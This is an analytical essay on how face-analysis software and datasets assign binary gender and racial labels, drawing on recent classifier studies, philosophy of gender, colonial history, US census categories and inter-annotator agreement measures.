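Developers also depend less on dedicated gender classifiers than they did. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, asked four general-purpose models for the gender of people in photographs and permitted only two answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the dataset's labels for 96.7 per cent of the pictures in one collection and 97.5 per cent in another. None of the four models refused or left a blank for any picture. Google's vision service had no gender classifier in 2019, but developers can now get gender labels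 from a Google model with a short written instruction.

OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, using 400 million pairs. Users can therefore compare a face with any phrase they choose. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared each face with phrases such as "a portrait photo of a man" and the same phrase with "woman". They subtracted the similarity to the female phrase from the similarity to the male one, and classified the face as male if the result was above zero and female otherwise. Their classifications matched 95.54 per cent of the labels on 11,299 Adience pictures. The binary came entirely from the researchers' choice of phrases and the subtraction.

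Their results for pictures of the eyes alone show that developers also decide where the border lies. With the border at zero, the best version of CLIP labelled 98.8 per cent of the men correctly but only 54.86 per cent of the women. The researchers then moved the border to balance the two rates, which became 82.5 per cent for men and 87.64 per cent for women. These rates imply that the move changed the labels of about a quarter of the people from "male" to "female", although the pictures and the model stayed the same.

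*Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) calls gender a "binary recognition task" and reports 99.89 per cent accuracy on pictures of pedestrians, with four errors in 3,800. The score measures how often the classifier matches the two labels in its dataset, not how many of the pedestrians would have chosen those labels.

Researchers who study bias now use classifiers with only two gender labels to measure it. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) presents a method for making image generators depict more varied groups, and takes all its gender figures from the classifier FairFace. The researchers validated FairFace on 1,832 computer-generated faces, counting a label as correct if it matched the gender requested in the prompt, and found it more than 99 per cent accurate. But a generator asked for "three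 Black women" tends to draw people who look conventionally female, so the test mostly shows that the generator and classifier share conventions about gender.

Other recent papers state more clearly what they measure. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) labels 8,100 generated pictures "Man" or "Woman" but specifies that the labels stand in for perceived gender presentation, not self-identified gender. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) examines 202,599 celebrity pictures in which gender is a single yes-or-no attribute, "Male", so anyone not marked male is female by default. It treats the two values as perceived categories and draws no conclusions about gender identity, non-binary people or biological sex. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) goes slightly further by including a small trial of androgynous faces, and it also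 warns that presentation is not identity.

These papers are examples, not a systematic sample, so they cannot provide a new percentage to compare with Keyes's 94.8. The closest to a repeat of that count is *Beyond the binary* (2024), which reviewed 107 papers on speech software from ten years. It found that 86 per cent treated gender as binary, 73.8 per cent did not define it, and 80.4 per cent did not distinguish it from sex. Definitions and non-binary descriptions became somewhat more common from 2023, but most papers that year still lacked them.

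The newer caveats address part of the criticism, but the labels have not changed. *Newer Is Not Fairer* still compares a male rate of 76.4 per cent with a baseline of 50 per cent, which makes sense only if every picture shows either a man or a woman.

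## What a face shows about gender

A label such as "female" may or may not match four facts about the person in a photograph: their sexed anatomy, their gender expression, the gender an observer perceives, and their gender identity. In most people the four agree, so a program's high score on ordinary photographs doesn't show which one it tracks. Photographs of people in whom the four differ are better evidence.

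### Cases in which the four come apart

| Person | Anatomy | Expression | Usual perception | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans man before hormone treatment | Female | Masculine | A woman, or a boy | Man |
| The same man after years of testosterone | Mixed | Masculine | A man | Man |
| Drag queen on stage | Male | Very feminine | A man in drag, or a woman | Man |
| Butch woman | Female | Masculine | A woman or a man | Woman |
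| Woman with complete androgen insensitivity | Mixed | Feminine | A woman | Woman |

These are typical examples, and another photograph could change a stranger's guess. Testosterone gives the trans man a beard and a different facial shape but does not change his chromosomes. If a classifier labels him "female" before treatment and "male" afterwards, it has responded to a change in his body, although his identity stayed the same. Make-up can change the drag queen's label within an evening.

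A woman with complete androgen insensitivity has XY chromosomes and internal testes, but her body does not respond to testosterone and develops an outwardly female form. People who define sex by chromosomes will call the label "female" an error, while people who define it by outward anatomy will call it correct. A photograph cannot resolve their disagreement, because it is about what the word means.

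In the 2019 audit by Scheuerman and colleagues, classifiers were much less accurate on trans men than on men in general, so their classifications do not reflect identity alone. But the audit could not show whether those classifications were based on anatomy, gender expression or the habits of annotators.

In the dispute over the women-only app Giggle, the app's software accepted a selfie of Roxanne Tickle, whose birth certificate records her as female. A human reviewer, probably the founder Sally Grover, rejected the same selfie. The company had set the software to err towards letting people in, so it may have rated Tickle more likely to be a man and still accepted her.

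In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia ruled that Grover and the company had unlawfully discriminated against Tickle by excluding her because of her gender-related appearance. The Australian statute counts appearance as part of gender identity, so it combines two of the four facts. The High Court refused leave to appeal in September 2026, according to Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), a blog post that disagrees with the decision.

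### How people tell sex from a face

Burton, Bruce and Dench (1993), in *What's the difference between men and women?*, showed people photographs of adults wearing swimming caps over their hair. The viewers identified the sex of 96 per cent of the faces, so people can evidently make this judgement without seeing a hairstyle.

The researchers then tried to match this performance using measurements of 91 men and 88 women. They used a discriminant function, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. With twelve distances measured on the front of the face, it classified 85 per cent of the people correctly. Six three-dimensional distances did equally well, and sixteen measurements of both kinds reached 94 per cent. The visible difference between the sexes thus consists of many small differences that overlap between men and women. The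 function's results correlated only imperfectly with people's judgements, so the viewers were probably using other cues.

*Sex discrimination* (Bruce, Burton et al., 1993) compared photographs with laser scans, which record only a head's shape, to find the cues people use to tell male faces from female ones. People were considerably less accurate with the scans, which suggests that they rely partly on eyebrows and skin texture. Shape also mattered. The average male head had a more protruding nose and brow and a more prominent chin and jaw, and altering the noses and chins changed how masculine or feminine the heads looked.

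Psychologists have disagreed about which facial feature matters most for judging gender. In research that Haseltine summarises, one study found that people were slowest to judge gender when they could not see the nose, while another found that the nose was the only feature that carried no information about gender when shown alone. Bruce and colleagues found that covering the eyes and eyebrows had the largest effect. These results are compatible if a face contains more cues than an observer needs, because covering a feature and showing it alone are different tests.

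The experiments refute the idea that people distinguish men from women only by hair and make-up. Most adult faces give some indication of their owner's anatomy. Observers do worse with children's faces, as one would expect if puberty produces much of the difference. Puberty's effect on the face would also help explain why hormone treatment changes how strangers perceive a trans person. But covering the hair with a swimming cap doesn't remove every sign of gender expression, since many people shape their eyebrows. The 96 per cent accuracy on ordinary adults also doesn't apply to a butch woman with a strong jaw, who is more likely than most women to have a stranger question her sex.

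### Which parts of a face affect a classifier

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) investigated why IBM's commercial gender classifier made more errors on dark-skinned women. On pictures of 1,204 members of parliament from African and European countries, the classifier labelled 82.5 per cent of dark-skinned women correctly, compared with at least 98.5 per cent of light-skinned women and of men of either skin type.

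The team, most of whom worked at IBM, first changed only the brightness of the skin. Lightening the pictures of 212 dark-skinned women corrected 5 labels with one method and 9 with another. The researchers concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. This is roughly right for the whole group, but the classifier had mislabelled only about 37 of them, so lightening corrected between a seventh and a quarter of the errors.

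The classifier was more accurate for women with long hair. It correctly classified 92 per cent of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75 per cent of those with short hair. For light-skinned women, the figures were 99.5 and 90 per cent. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women in the collection (72 per cent, against 46 per cent of the light-skinned women). Going by these rates, the difference in hair length accounts for about 4 percentage points of the roughly 15-point gap in accuracy between the two groups.

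To remove hair, the team trained other classifiers on closely cropped faces, and these still did worse on dark-skinned women. One correctly classified 66.3 per cent of dark-skinned women and 80.6 per cent of light-skinned women. Unequal accuracy can therefore arise without any information about hair, though the commercial classifier's own results still suggest that it used hair.

Finally, the researchers looked for the smallest part of a picture that would be enough to produce the same label. Call this part Δ, and let *z*(same) and *z*(other) be the numbers that the program computes from Δ alone for the original label and for the other one. The method chooses Δ to minimise

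*c* · max[*z*(other) − *z*(same), −κ] + β · ‖Δ‖₁ + ‖Δ‖₂²

The first term falls as Δ by itself points more strongly to the original label, until that label's lead reaches κ. The other two terms are the sum of the absolute pixel values, multiplied by β, and the sum of the squared pixel values. Both are smaller when Δ has few, faint pixels. The constants *c*, β and κ set the balance between the terms.

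For women, the method picked out the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips in pink or red. For men, it picked out the nose and forehead. The researchers suspected that the program had learned from photographs of celebrities, who wear more make-up than most people, to associate make-up with women.

This result has two weaknesses. The researchers could not see inside the commercial product, so they applied the method to a simpler network they had trained on 162,768 celebrity pictures. That network labelled only 70.5 per cent of dark-skinned women correctly. The method also finds features that are sufficient for a label, but others may be too. *Facial Gender Classification* reports that neural networks can classify gender well from the mouth alone, the nose alone, or a face without the eyes.

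This network used both lipstick, which is gender expression, and cheekbones, which are anatomy, to assign a single label. A woman who isn't wearing make-up gives such a program less evidence that she is a woman, although neither her sex nor her identity depends on make-up.

### Cues outside the person

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, tested how much of a photograph they could remove before a classifier could no longer predict gender. They used everyday scenes from two widely used collections, COCO and OpenImages. The labels recorded perceived gender, and the team took the COCO labels from written captions. They trained and tested a new classifier on each altered version of the photographs.

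They scored the classifiers by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen picture labelled female gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen picture labelled male, so guessing gives 50 per cent. These were the results for COCO:

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
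| The person against a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Skateboards and ties pointed to "male", and handbags and hair driers to "female". A picture's average colour also helped predict the label, probably because many pictures of men showed grassy sports fields while many pictures of women were close-ups, generally of lighter-skinned people. On average, women took up 18 per cent of the picture's area and men 13 per cent.

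Meister and colleagues conclude that gender prediction is nearly incoherent. They suggest that a program may be predicting the gender of whoever is most likely to hold an umbrella, and that its output has little to do with what its designer meant by gender. The results support a narrower conclusion, because they show what a program can use when nothing better is available, and each figure comes from a separately trained program. Once the person was visible, adding the background raised the score by only 0.7 points. The researchers also noticed that a visible person made the program more confident in unusual cases, such as a woman playing tennis.

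The background matters more when a person appears small, blurred or turned away. A classifier can then base its label on a skateboard. Such a label reflects who tends to appear with skateboards in a collection of photographs, and the skateboard is not evidence of the person's anatomy or identity. A tightly cropped face provides fewer such cues, but they can still include lipstick.

### Sex as natural and visible

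One defence of classifiers is that sex is binary, natural and usually visible. On this view, a program that labels faces "male" or "female" does not reify anything, because it reports a biological fact, though sometimes incorrectly. In *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020), the philosopher Alex Byrne defends the related view that the word "woman" names a biological category, as dictionaries suggest. He points out that one would expect English to have a word for adult human females, and that "woman" is the only candidate.

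Defenders of the binary can add that human reproduction involves only two kinds of reproductive cell. Intersex conditions make some people hard to classify, but hard cases don't prove that people invented the distinction, any more than dusk proves that they invented the difference between day and night.

The philosopher Robin Dembroff replied to Byrne in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender* (2021), objecting to his assumptions and method. One difficulty for Byrne is that a word can have both a biological and a social use. "Mother," for example, can mean the woman who gave birth to a child or the woman who adopted it. Evidence that "woman" often means "adult human female" therefore doesn't rule out that it also names a social category.

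If the label refers only to reproductive sex, Byrne's view gives a good reason to reject premise 1, the claim that people made the boundaries. It does less to defend the software. A classifier that responds to lipstick uses a convention to estimate a biological fact, and its output does not separate the two. Even if sex is natural, presenting the result as something the face simply reveals exaggerates how visible sex is. Grover regards sex at birth as the only valid basis for calling someone a woman, and by that standard her software misclassified Tickle. People who share her view therefore have reason to distrust face classifiers too.

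### Gender as identity

A second position is that gender is a matter of identity, which no image can determine. Katharine Jenkins developed an influential version in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016), in response to the philosopher Sally Haslanger. In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000), Haslanger had defined women as people whom a society subordinates because of observed or imagined bodily features that it takes as evidence of a female role in reproduction. A face may show some of those features but not whether the person is subordinated because of them.

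Jenkins objected that this definition leaves out trans women whom others do not perceive as women. She distinguished gender as a class into which society puts people from gender as an identity. For Jenkins, someone has a female gender identity if she has an internal "map" formed to guide a person classed as a woman through the social and material realities typical of women's lives. A trans woman can have such a map even if everyone around her treats her as a man. A photograph cannot record this map, although it might record how others see her.

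Dembroff's *Beyond Binary* (2020) explains why adding a third label would not help. It describes genderqueer people as a group whose members collectively resist the assumption that everyone is exclusively a man or a woman. They may do so through dress, the pronouns they ask for, or how they think of themselves. What they share need not be visible, so a classifier has no reliable pattern to learn.

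A face can be evidence of gender identity even though no image can settle it, just as a wince is a good sign of a headache that nobody can see. Most people's identity matches what strangers perceive, so a face is strong statistical evidence of identity in the general population. But what a person says about their own identity is almost always better evidence than a guess from their face, and should take precedence over it.

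A harder question for the identity view is what a person identifies as, if having a woman's identity involves no particular body, behaviour or social treatment. Jenkins's answer refers to the people whom society treats as women, so in her account identity depends on a social category even though it is a fact about an individual's mind. Premise 1 therefore holds for identity in a limited form, because people made the categories in which an individual understands their sense of self, but not the sense of self.

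### Gender as something people do

The sociologists Candace West and Don Zimmerman put forward a third position in *Doing Gender* (1987). They separated sex, which rests on agreed biological criteria, from "sex category", which people assign to each other in everyday life without checking those criteria. Strangers look at hair, clothes and bearing and presume that the anatomy matches. West and Zimmerman defined gender as continually behaving in ways that others will judge appropriate to one's sex category.

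Their main example was Agnes, a trans woman whom the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had studied. Agnes had to learn deliberately what other women did from habit, which revealed the work everyone does to be recognised as a man or a woman.

In *Gender Trouble* (1990), the philosopher Judith Butler argued that people's repeated acts create the appearance of an inner gender, which then seems to cause those acts. For Butler, drag imitates femininity so openly that it suggests ordinary femininity is also an imitation with no original. Butler also questioned whether people can identify biological sex without relying on ideas about gender.

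This position best explains the role of make-up. The network that picked out pink lips had learned a convention for presenting oneself as a woman. On this view, a program that checks faces at the entrance to an app adds another standard of appearance that people must meet, and it tends to misclassify those who present themselves unconventionally.

The swimming-cap experiment limits what the position can explain. Viewers could tell men's faces from women's with most conventional signs of gender removed, and even the laser scans gave them useful information about shape. West and Zimmerman can accept this, since they never denied that bodies differ. The finding is harder to reconcile with a strong reading of Butler on which the physical difference is itself a product of gender norms, although a defender can say that norms lead people to sort faces by this difference rather than another.

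The position also seems to give strangers too much authority. If gender were whatever others perceived it to be, a trans man whom everyone took for a woman would be a woman. West and Zimmerman avoid this result if they are describing how people hold each other to account, because that description leaves open who is right about a particular person's gender.

For classifiers, the three positions conflict less than they seem to. Reproductive sex may have a natural boundary while conventions of dress have a social one, and a face gives some evidence of both. The strict claim that gender is visible fails under all three positions, because appearance can mislead about anatomy, can't settle identity, and shows only one moment of a continuing activity.

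### The argument from colonial history

The cue studies don't explain why researchers began looking for gender in faces. In *Auto-essentialization*, Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) combine two histories to argue that this search continues a colonial project. They use "auto-essentialization" to mean the use of automated technology to reinstate ideas of essential difference that colonial rule established.

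Colonial governments imposed a division into men and women on societies that had other arrangements. In India, British officials saw hijras' gender as deviant and tried to make the community gradually disappear, partly through criminal law. European scientists meanwhile treated a sharp difference between the sexes as a sign of racial superiority, and ranked people lower if their bodies seemed less sharply divided into male and female. The physician Havelock Ellis used measurements of women's pelvises to claim that white women's broad hips were a mark of the "highest human races".

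Physiognomists claimed to read character from facial features, and the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso used skull measurements to argue that criminality was inherited. In the 1930s, Belgian scientists measured the heads and features of Rwandans and ranked Tutsi above Hutu. The colonial government put ethnicity on identity cards in 1933, and killers relied on such cards in the 1994 genocide.

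In the authors' view, facial gender classifiers combine these two practices by treating binary sex as an essence visible in the face and white faces as the model. The authors cite the audit *Gender Shades*, which found commercial classifiers least accurate on darker-skinned women, and an artwork by its co-author Joy Buolamwini, in which Amazon's software labelled the journalist Ida B. Wells male with 92.9 per cent certainty. They also cite Karl Ricanek, who justified the HRT Transgender database by asking whether a terrorist could take hormones to get past face recognition at a border.

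The history explains why engineers might find a binary that is visible in the body too obvious to defend. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna acknowledge a gap in it as an account of where facial gender classifiers came from. Scientists who looked for the essence of sex mostly studied parts of the body other than the face, while those who studied the face were mostly interested in race and character. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna therefore call the combination of sex and the face new. But they do not trace any influence from Ellis or Lombroso to the engineers, and one of the earliest programs they discuss, SexNet from 1991, based its rationale on brain research.

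The paper's use of SexNet's results is also open to challenge. The program misclassified 8.1 per cent of faces, and people misclassified 11.6 per cent. The paper takes these errors to reveal the complexity of faces "rather than their binary essence". But a binary trait can still be hard to judge from a photograph. Observers would also make mistakes if they had to tell from photographs who was pregnant, although everyone either is or isn't. The errors are evidence against the claim that sex is perfectly visible in the face, but not against the claim that it is binary.

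The argument is stronger on race. If a tradition that took white women as the standard of femininity shaped the software, we would expect it to label Black women male more often, which is what the audits found. A simpler explanation is that the training collections mostly showed light-skinned celebrities. The two explanations are compatible, since history may help explain whose pictures fill those collections. But the companies in *Gender Shades* later improved their accuracy on darker-skinned women, which suggests that the racial gap was not built into the task.

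Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna accept that better accuracy may separate whiteness from gender in these programs, but argue that such a program would still look for the essence of gender in the structure of the face. However, a classifier needs only a correlation between pixels and labels, and a developer can use that correlation without believing that gender has an essence.

The second case, Giggle, shows that some customers do hold the belief. The app's website called its check "Bio-Science, not pseudo-science like phrenology". The evidence in court complicates this example, because the company had deliberately made the software lenient and had people review the pictures it accepted. Grover believed that womanhood was biological, but she trusted her own judgment of the pictures over the software's results.

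## Racial categories in face datasets

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument apply to race as well as gender, but the evidence differs. Nearly all gender classifiers use the same two labels, while researchers who label faces by race have no agreed list. One dataset has two categories and another has seven. This variety supports premise 1 by showing that developers choose the boundaries. It doesn't settle premise 2, because developers can still treat whichever list they choose as given, mutually exclusive and visible.

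### Six things called race

The word "race" covers several facts about a person that can disagree. Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, distinguishes six. Take a hypothetical woman in New York whose parents came from the Dominican Republic:

| Dimension | What it records | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How she describes herself in her own words | Afro-Dominican |
| Self-classification | The box she ticks on a form | Hispanic or Latino |
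| Observed race | What other people take her to be | Black |
| Reflected race | What she thinks other people take her to be | Latina |
| Phenotype | Her physical appearance | Brown skin, curly hair |
| Racial ancestry | Where her ancestors came from | West Africa and Spain |

The only possible mistake in this example is her belief about how others see her. The six dimensions are correlated, but Roth warns that choosing one over another can change a study's findings about racial inequality.

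Hanna and colleagues adapted the list for research on fair algorithms and matched each dimension of race to the research questions it suits. A study of voting should ask people how they identify racially, while a study of racial profiling should record how they look to a stranger. For discrimination at work, a better measure is how someone is perceived after a conversation, when accent and surname also influence the judgment. They left out ancestry because geneticists and sociologists have criticised the use of "race" to describe genetic ancestry. They also cite evidence that self-identification can change with a person's arrest record or class.

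Hanna and colleagues suggest that phenotype and observed race merge in computer vision, because a program can "see" only physical appearance. This is true of the program's input but not of its ground truth, which consists of annotators' labels. Those labels record observed race, and annotators may have relied on clothes or surroundings that a cropped picture leaves out. A race classifier trained on them therefore estimates how its annotators would have labeled a face, which may differ from how that person would describe their own race.

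### How often observers agree with the person

In *Shades of Race*, Feliciano (2016) compared observed race with self-identification using 4,676 profiles from the US dating site Match.com. The daters had identified themselves as Black, White or Latino, alone or in combination with other groups. At least seven students judged each dater's race from the photographs alone. Feliciano assigned a dater to a category if at least 60 per cent of the observers chose it.

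The observers' classification matched the self-identification of 98 per cent of the daters who identified only as Black, 93 per cent of those who identified only as White, and about 81 per cent of those who identified only as Latino. Of the daters who identified as both Black and White, the observers classified 59 per cent as only Black. Of those who identified as both White and Latino, they classified 48 per cent as Latino and 22 per cent as White, and did not settle on a single race for the other 30 per cent.

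Skin colour had the largest effect on how daters were racially classified. With other features held constant, a dater with dark skin was 76 percentage points more likely to be classified as Black than one with light skin. Medium skin made a classification of "Latino" more likely. Nose shape had no effect, but hair did, including braids, which are a style people choose.

These results strongly support the belief that race is visible, at least to American observers, for people who identify as only Black or only White. The support is weaker for Latinos and weaker still for people with several identities. Feliciano chose similar numbers of daters from each group and left out those who identified only as Asian or Native American, so the rates do not describe the US population.

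Observers could choose "other" on the form and write in a mixed background, but they usually chose one race. A classifier that must return one label therefore imposes a rule that its annotators may already follow by habit.

### Categories that governments redraw

Many datasets take their racial categories from the US census, and the US government has changed those categories repeatedly. Since 1977, federal agencies have followed a common standard, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the standard's history.

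| Version | Main rules |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, White. Hispanic origin is a separate ethnicity. |
| 1997 | Asians and Pacific Islanders become separate races. People may choose more than one race. |
| 2024 | One question covers race and ethnicity. "Hispanic or Latino" and the new "Middle Eastern or North African" stand beside the other categories. |

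Officials also changed which dimension of race they meant to record. The 1977 version assigned a person of mixed background to the category that best reflected "recognition in his community", which is observed race. The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method, except where observation was more practical.

Before 2024, US federal statistics counted someone of Lebanese descent as White. The new standard classifies the same person as Middle Eastern or North African, although their face and ancestry have not changed. The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) describes the categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

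The reasons for the revision are relevant to premise 1. The Office of Management and Budget cited evidence about how people answer forms, whereas biologists who reclassify an animal normally cite a discovery about the animal. In the 2020 census, 43.5 per cent of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino either gave no race or were counted as "Some Other Race". Members of the public had also long objected to classifying Middle Eastern people as White.

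In a 2015 Census Bureau test, adding a Middle Eastern or North African option to the form changed the answers of some groups. The share of Armenian respondents choosing White fell from 90.8 per cent without the option to 79.0 per cent with it, and 12.6 per cent chose the new category. Among Sudanese respondents, the share choosing Black fell from 98.4 to 87.2 per cent. Somali respondents' answers hardly changed, and none or almost none chose the new category.

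In smaller interviews, officials recruited people who had said they were both Latino and Black, and about half of them ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question. The 2015 test found no significant difference between the two formats in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos, so the effect may not carry over to the whole population. The interviews still show that the same person can give different answers without changing how they see themselves.

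Khan and Fu (2021) acknowledge in *One Label, One Billion Faces* that human genes vary with geography and correlate with traditional ideas of race, but that the groups overlap substantially. Someone who believes races are natural could argue that official lists are rough administrative versions of these real differences in ancestry. But premise 1 concerns only the boundaries between categories, which can be conventional even if the underlying variation is natural.

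Agencies have until March 2029 to adopt the 2024 categories, but the 2030 census may not ask about race. In September 2026, the Trump administration proposed dropping the question. The Census Bureau argued that the census "should be colorblind" and called race an immaterial characteristic, according to ABC News' *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data* (2026). NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes that the census has asked about race since 1790 and that Congress has the final say.

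A face dataset does not automatically reflect such changes. If annotators labelled Lebanese faces "White" in 2019, a program trained on those labels will keep classifying similar faces as "White" until a developer relabels the pictures and retrains the program.

### What the makers of image databases explain

In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined how researchers define race and gender when they build collections of face images. They identified 92 image databases through 277 papers on facial analysis published between 2014 and 2019, then read the databases' documentation. The documentation for 34 databases contained nothing about race or gender. Another 25 came with only summary figures, such as the percentage of women. The remaining 33 labelled each image by gender, and 15 of those also labelled race.

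The team then checked whether the creators had given a source for their categories, such as earlier research, and whether they had described how annotators assigned the labels.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Databases with labels for each image | 15 | 33 |
| Source and annotation process both explained | 3 | 2 |
| Only the annotation process explained | 3 | 2 |
| Neither explained | 9 | 29 |

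Of the 25 databases with summary figures, only VGGFace2 had a source for its categories. Its creators took celebrities' ethnicity from Freebase, an online database of facts. Researchers who said nothing about where racial labels came from often described lighting and camera angles at length.

Face datasets had little in common in their racial labels. The Radboud Faces Database had two categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". The 10k US Adult Faces Database had seven categories, including "Hispanic", "Middle Eastern" and "other", and its creators took all seven from surveys of the online workers they had hired. Some of these labels name a nationality, some a region and some a colour, but they all imply that an observer could see the difference.

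The documentation of MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity pictures that is no longer available, used the terms "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid", which come from the racial science of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The collection's creators described these terms as covering "all the major races in the world". They did not label individual faces with the terms, and Scheuerman and colleagues did not find them in any other database, so the terms are poor evidence of what most researchers believed. But they show that engineers could adopt a discredited scheme without defending it. Other researchers went on to build new datasets from the same pictures.

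The pictures in the face dataset MORPH came from public records, which listed more than one race for 33 people. The MORPH team treated this as an inconsistency to resolve. They gave some people the race listed for at least half of their pictures, and judged others by eye if the team broadly agreed. They labeled people whose race they found hard to guess, including some of mixed race, as "Other". Each of the 33 people now has the same race label in every picture, so the finished dataset omits the conflicting records, which might have been evidence that race varies with the observer.

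Some researchers questioned racial categories and recorded phenotype instead. *Gender Shades* called racial and ethnic labels unstable and labelled the faces in its dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, by skin type. A dermatologist assigned the final labels on a standard medical scale. IBM's Diversity in Faces combined skin colour with measurements of the face. Both datasets avoided assigning anyone a race, although measuring skulls and faces to rank races has a long history.

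The survey thus supports premise 2 for most databases with racial labels. But a missing explanation of the categories shows only that the creators took them for granted when they wrote the documentation, and they may not have believed that races are natural kinds.

### Four datasets with the same four labels

Khan and Fu tested whether separate teams using the same racial categories sort people in much the same way, as they should if race were plainly visible in the face. They compared FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, four datasets that researchers had used to study fairness. All four have categories equivalent to Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. These four categories have no obvious place for Indigenous Americans, people from the Middle East or people of mixed background.

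They trained the same kind of neural network on 80 per cent of each dataset, so that each network would learn how that dataset's annotators tended to assign race. They then tested each network on the rest of its own dataset and on the other three.

| Training dataset | Faces | People | Accuracy on own dataset | Average accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
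| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Networks trained on one dataset labelled faces from the others much more accurately than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four labels, so the datasets' racial categories clearly have much in common. Every network was still less accurate on the other datasets than on its own, and the one trained on BFW had the largest drop. BFW has many pictures of only 800 people, so its network may have scored well on BFW partly by recognising individuals.

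A drop in accuracy could mean that annotators applied different rules, or only that the faces were unlike those the networks were trained on. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu divided each dataset into three parts and trained a new network on each part. For every dataset except LAOFIW, these networks agreed with one another more than the four networks trained on full datasets did, although each was trained on only a third as many pictures.

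Khan and Fu's experiment makes it plausible that face datasets follow different rules for assigning race, but it doesn't measure how much those rules differ. It therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that each dataset contains a "substantially unique racial system". On their agreement scale, where 1 is perfect, networks trained on the same dataset scored on average only 0.02 to 0.07 higher than networks trained on different ones. Some of that difference may come from the types of people and photographs each dataset's creators collected, rather than from the annotators' rules.

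### How to measure agreement

The scale is Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement among several judges with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of pairs of judges who agree, averaged over all the faces. *P*ₑ is the share who would agree if the judges assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

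Suppose four classifiers label four faces. Four classifiers make six pairs.

| Face | Labels | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Black, Black, Black, Black | 6 of 6 |
| B | Asian, Asian, Asian, Asian | 6 of 6 |
| C | White, White, White, South Asian | 3 of 6 |
| D | White, White, South Asian, South Asian | 2 of 6 |

Of the 24 pairs, 17 agree, so *P* is about 0.71. The 16 labels are 4 Black, 4 Asian, 5 White and 3 South Asian. Two labels drawn at random in these proportions match with probability (4² + 4² + 5² + 3²) / 16², or about 0.26. Kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 0.61.

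In the real experiment, average agreement between classifiers was highest for faces that the datasets labelled Black (0.78), followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.645) and White (0.615). Within individual datasets, agreement ranged from 0.44 for White faces in FairFace to 0.90 for Black faces in RFW. In the two datasets with several pictures of each person, the classifiers gave some people the same label in nearly every picture and repeatedly disagreed about others, a pattern that bad lighting in an occasional photograph would not produce.

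Khan and Fu next collected pictures of eight ethnic groups, choosing two from each region that the racial labels are supposed to cover:

| Expected label | Group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Black | Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| White | Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| White | Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| East Asian | Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| East Asian | Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
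| South Asian | Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| South Asian | Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

In each region, the classifiers agreed much more on one group than on the other. They applied the label "Asian" more consistently to Koreans than to Filipinos, and "White" more consistently to Icelanders than to Sardinians. The samples are small, and some pictures came from festivals or travel photographers, who may prefer people with a typical look. But a gap in agreement such as 0.96 against 0.47 is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

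The scores are more reliable as a ranking than as exact quantities. When nearly every label in a group is the same, the standard formula puts chance agreement close to 100%, so 34 Korean faces with a single dissenting label would get a kappa of about zero. A score of 0.96 is consistent with a fixed chance rate of one in four, which would give that score if two Korean faces had one dissenting label each. Khan and Fu do not explain how they calculated chance agreement within a single group, but they advise readers to compare the scores with one another.

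### What high agreement would show

How much people agree about a category does not show whether it is real or arbitrary. For example, people agree about the rules of chess, which they made, and disagree about what counts as a planet.

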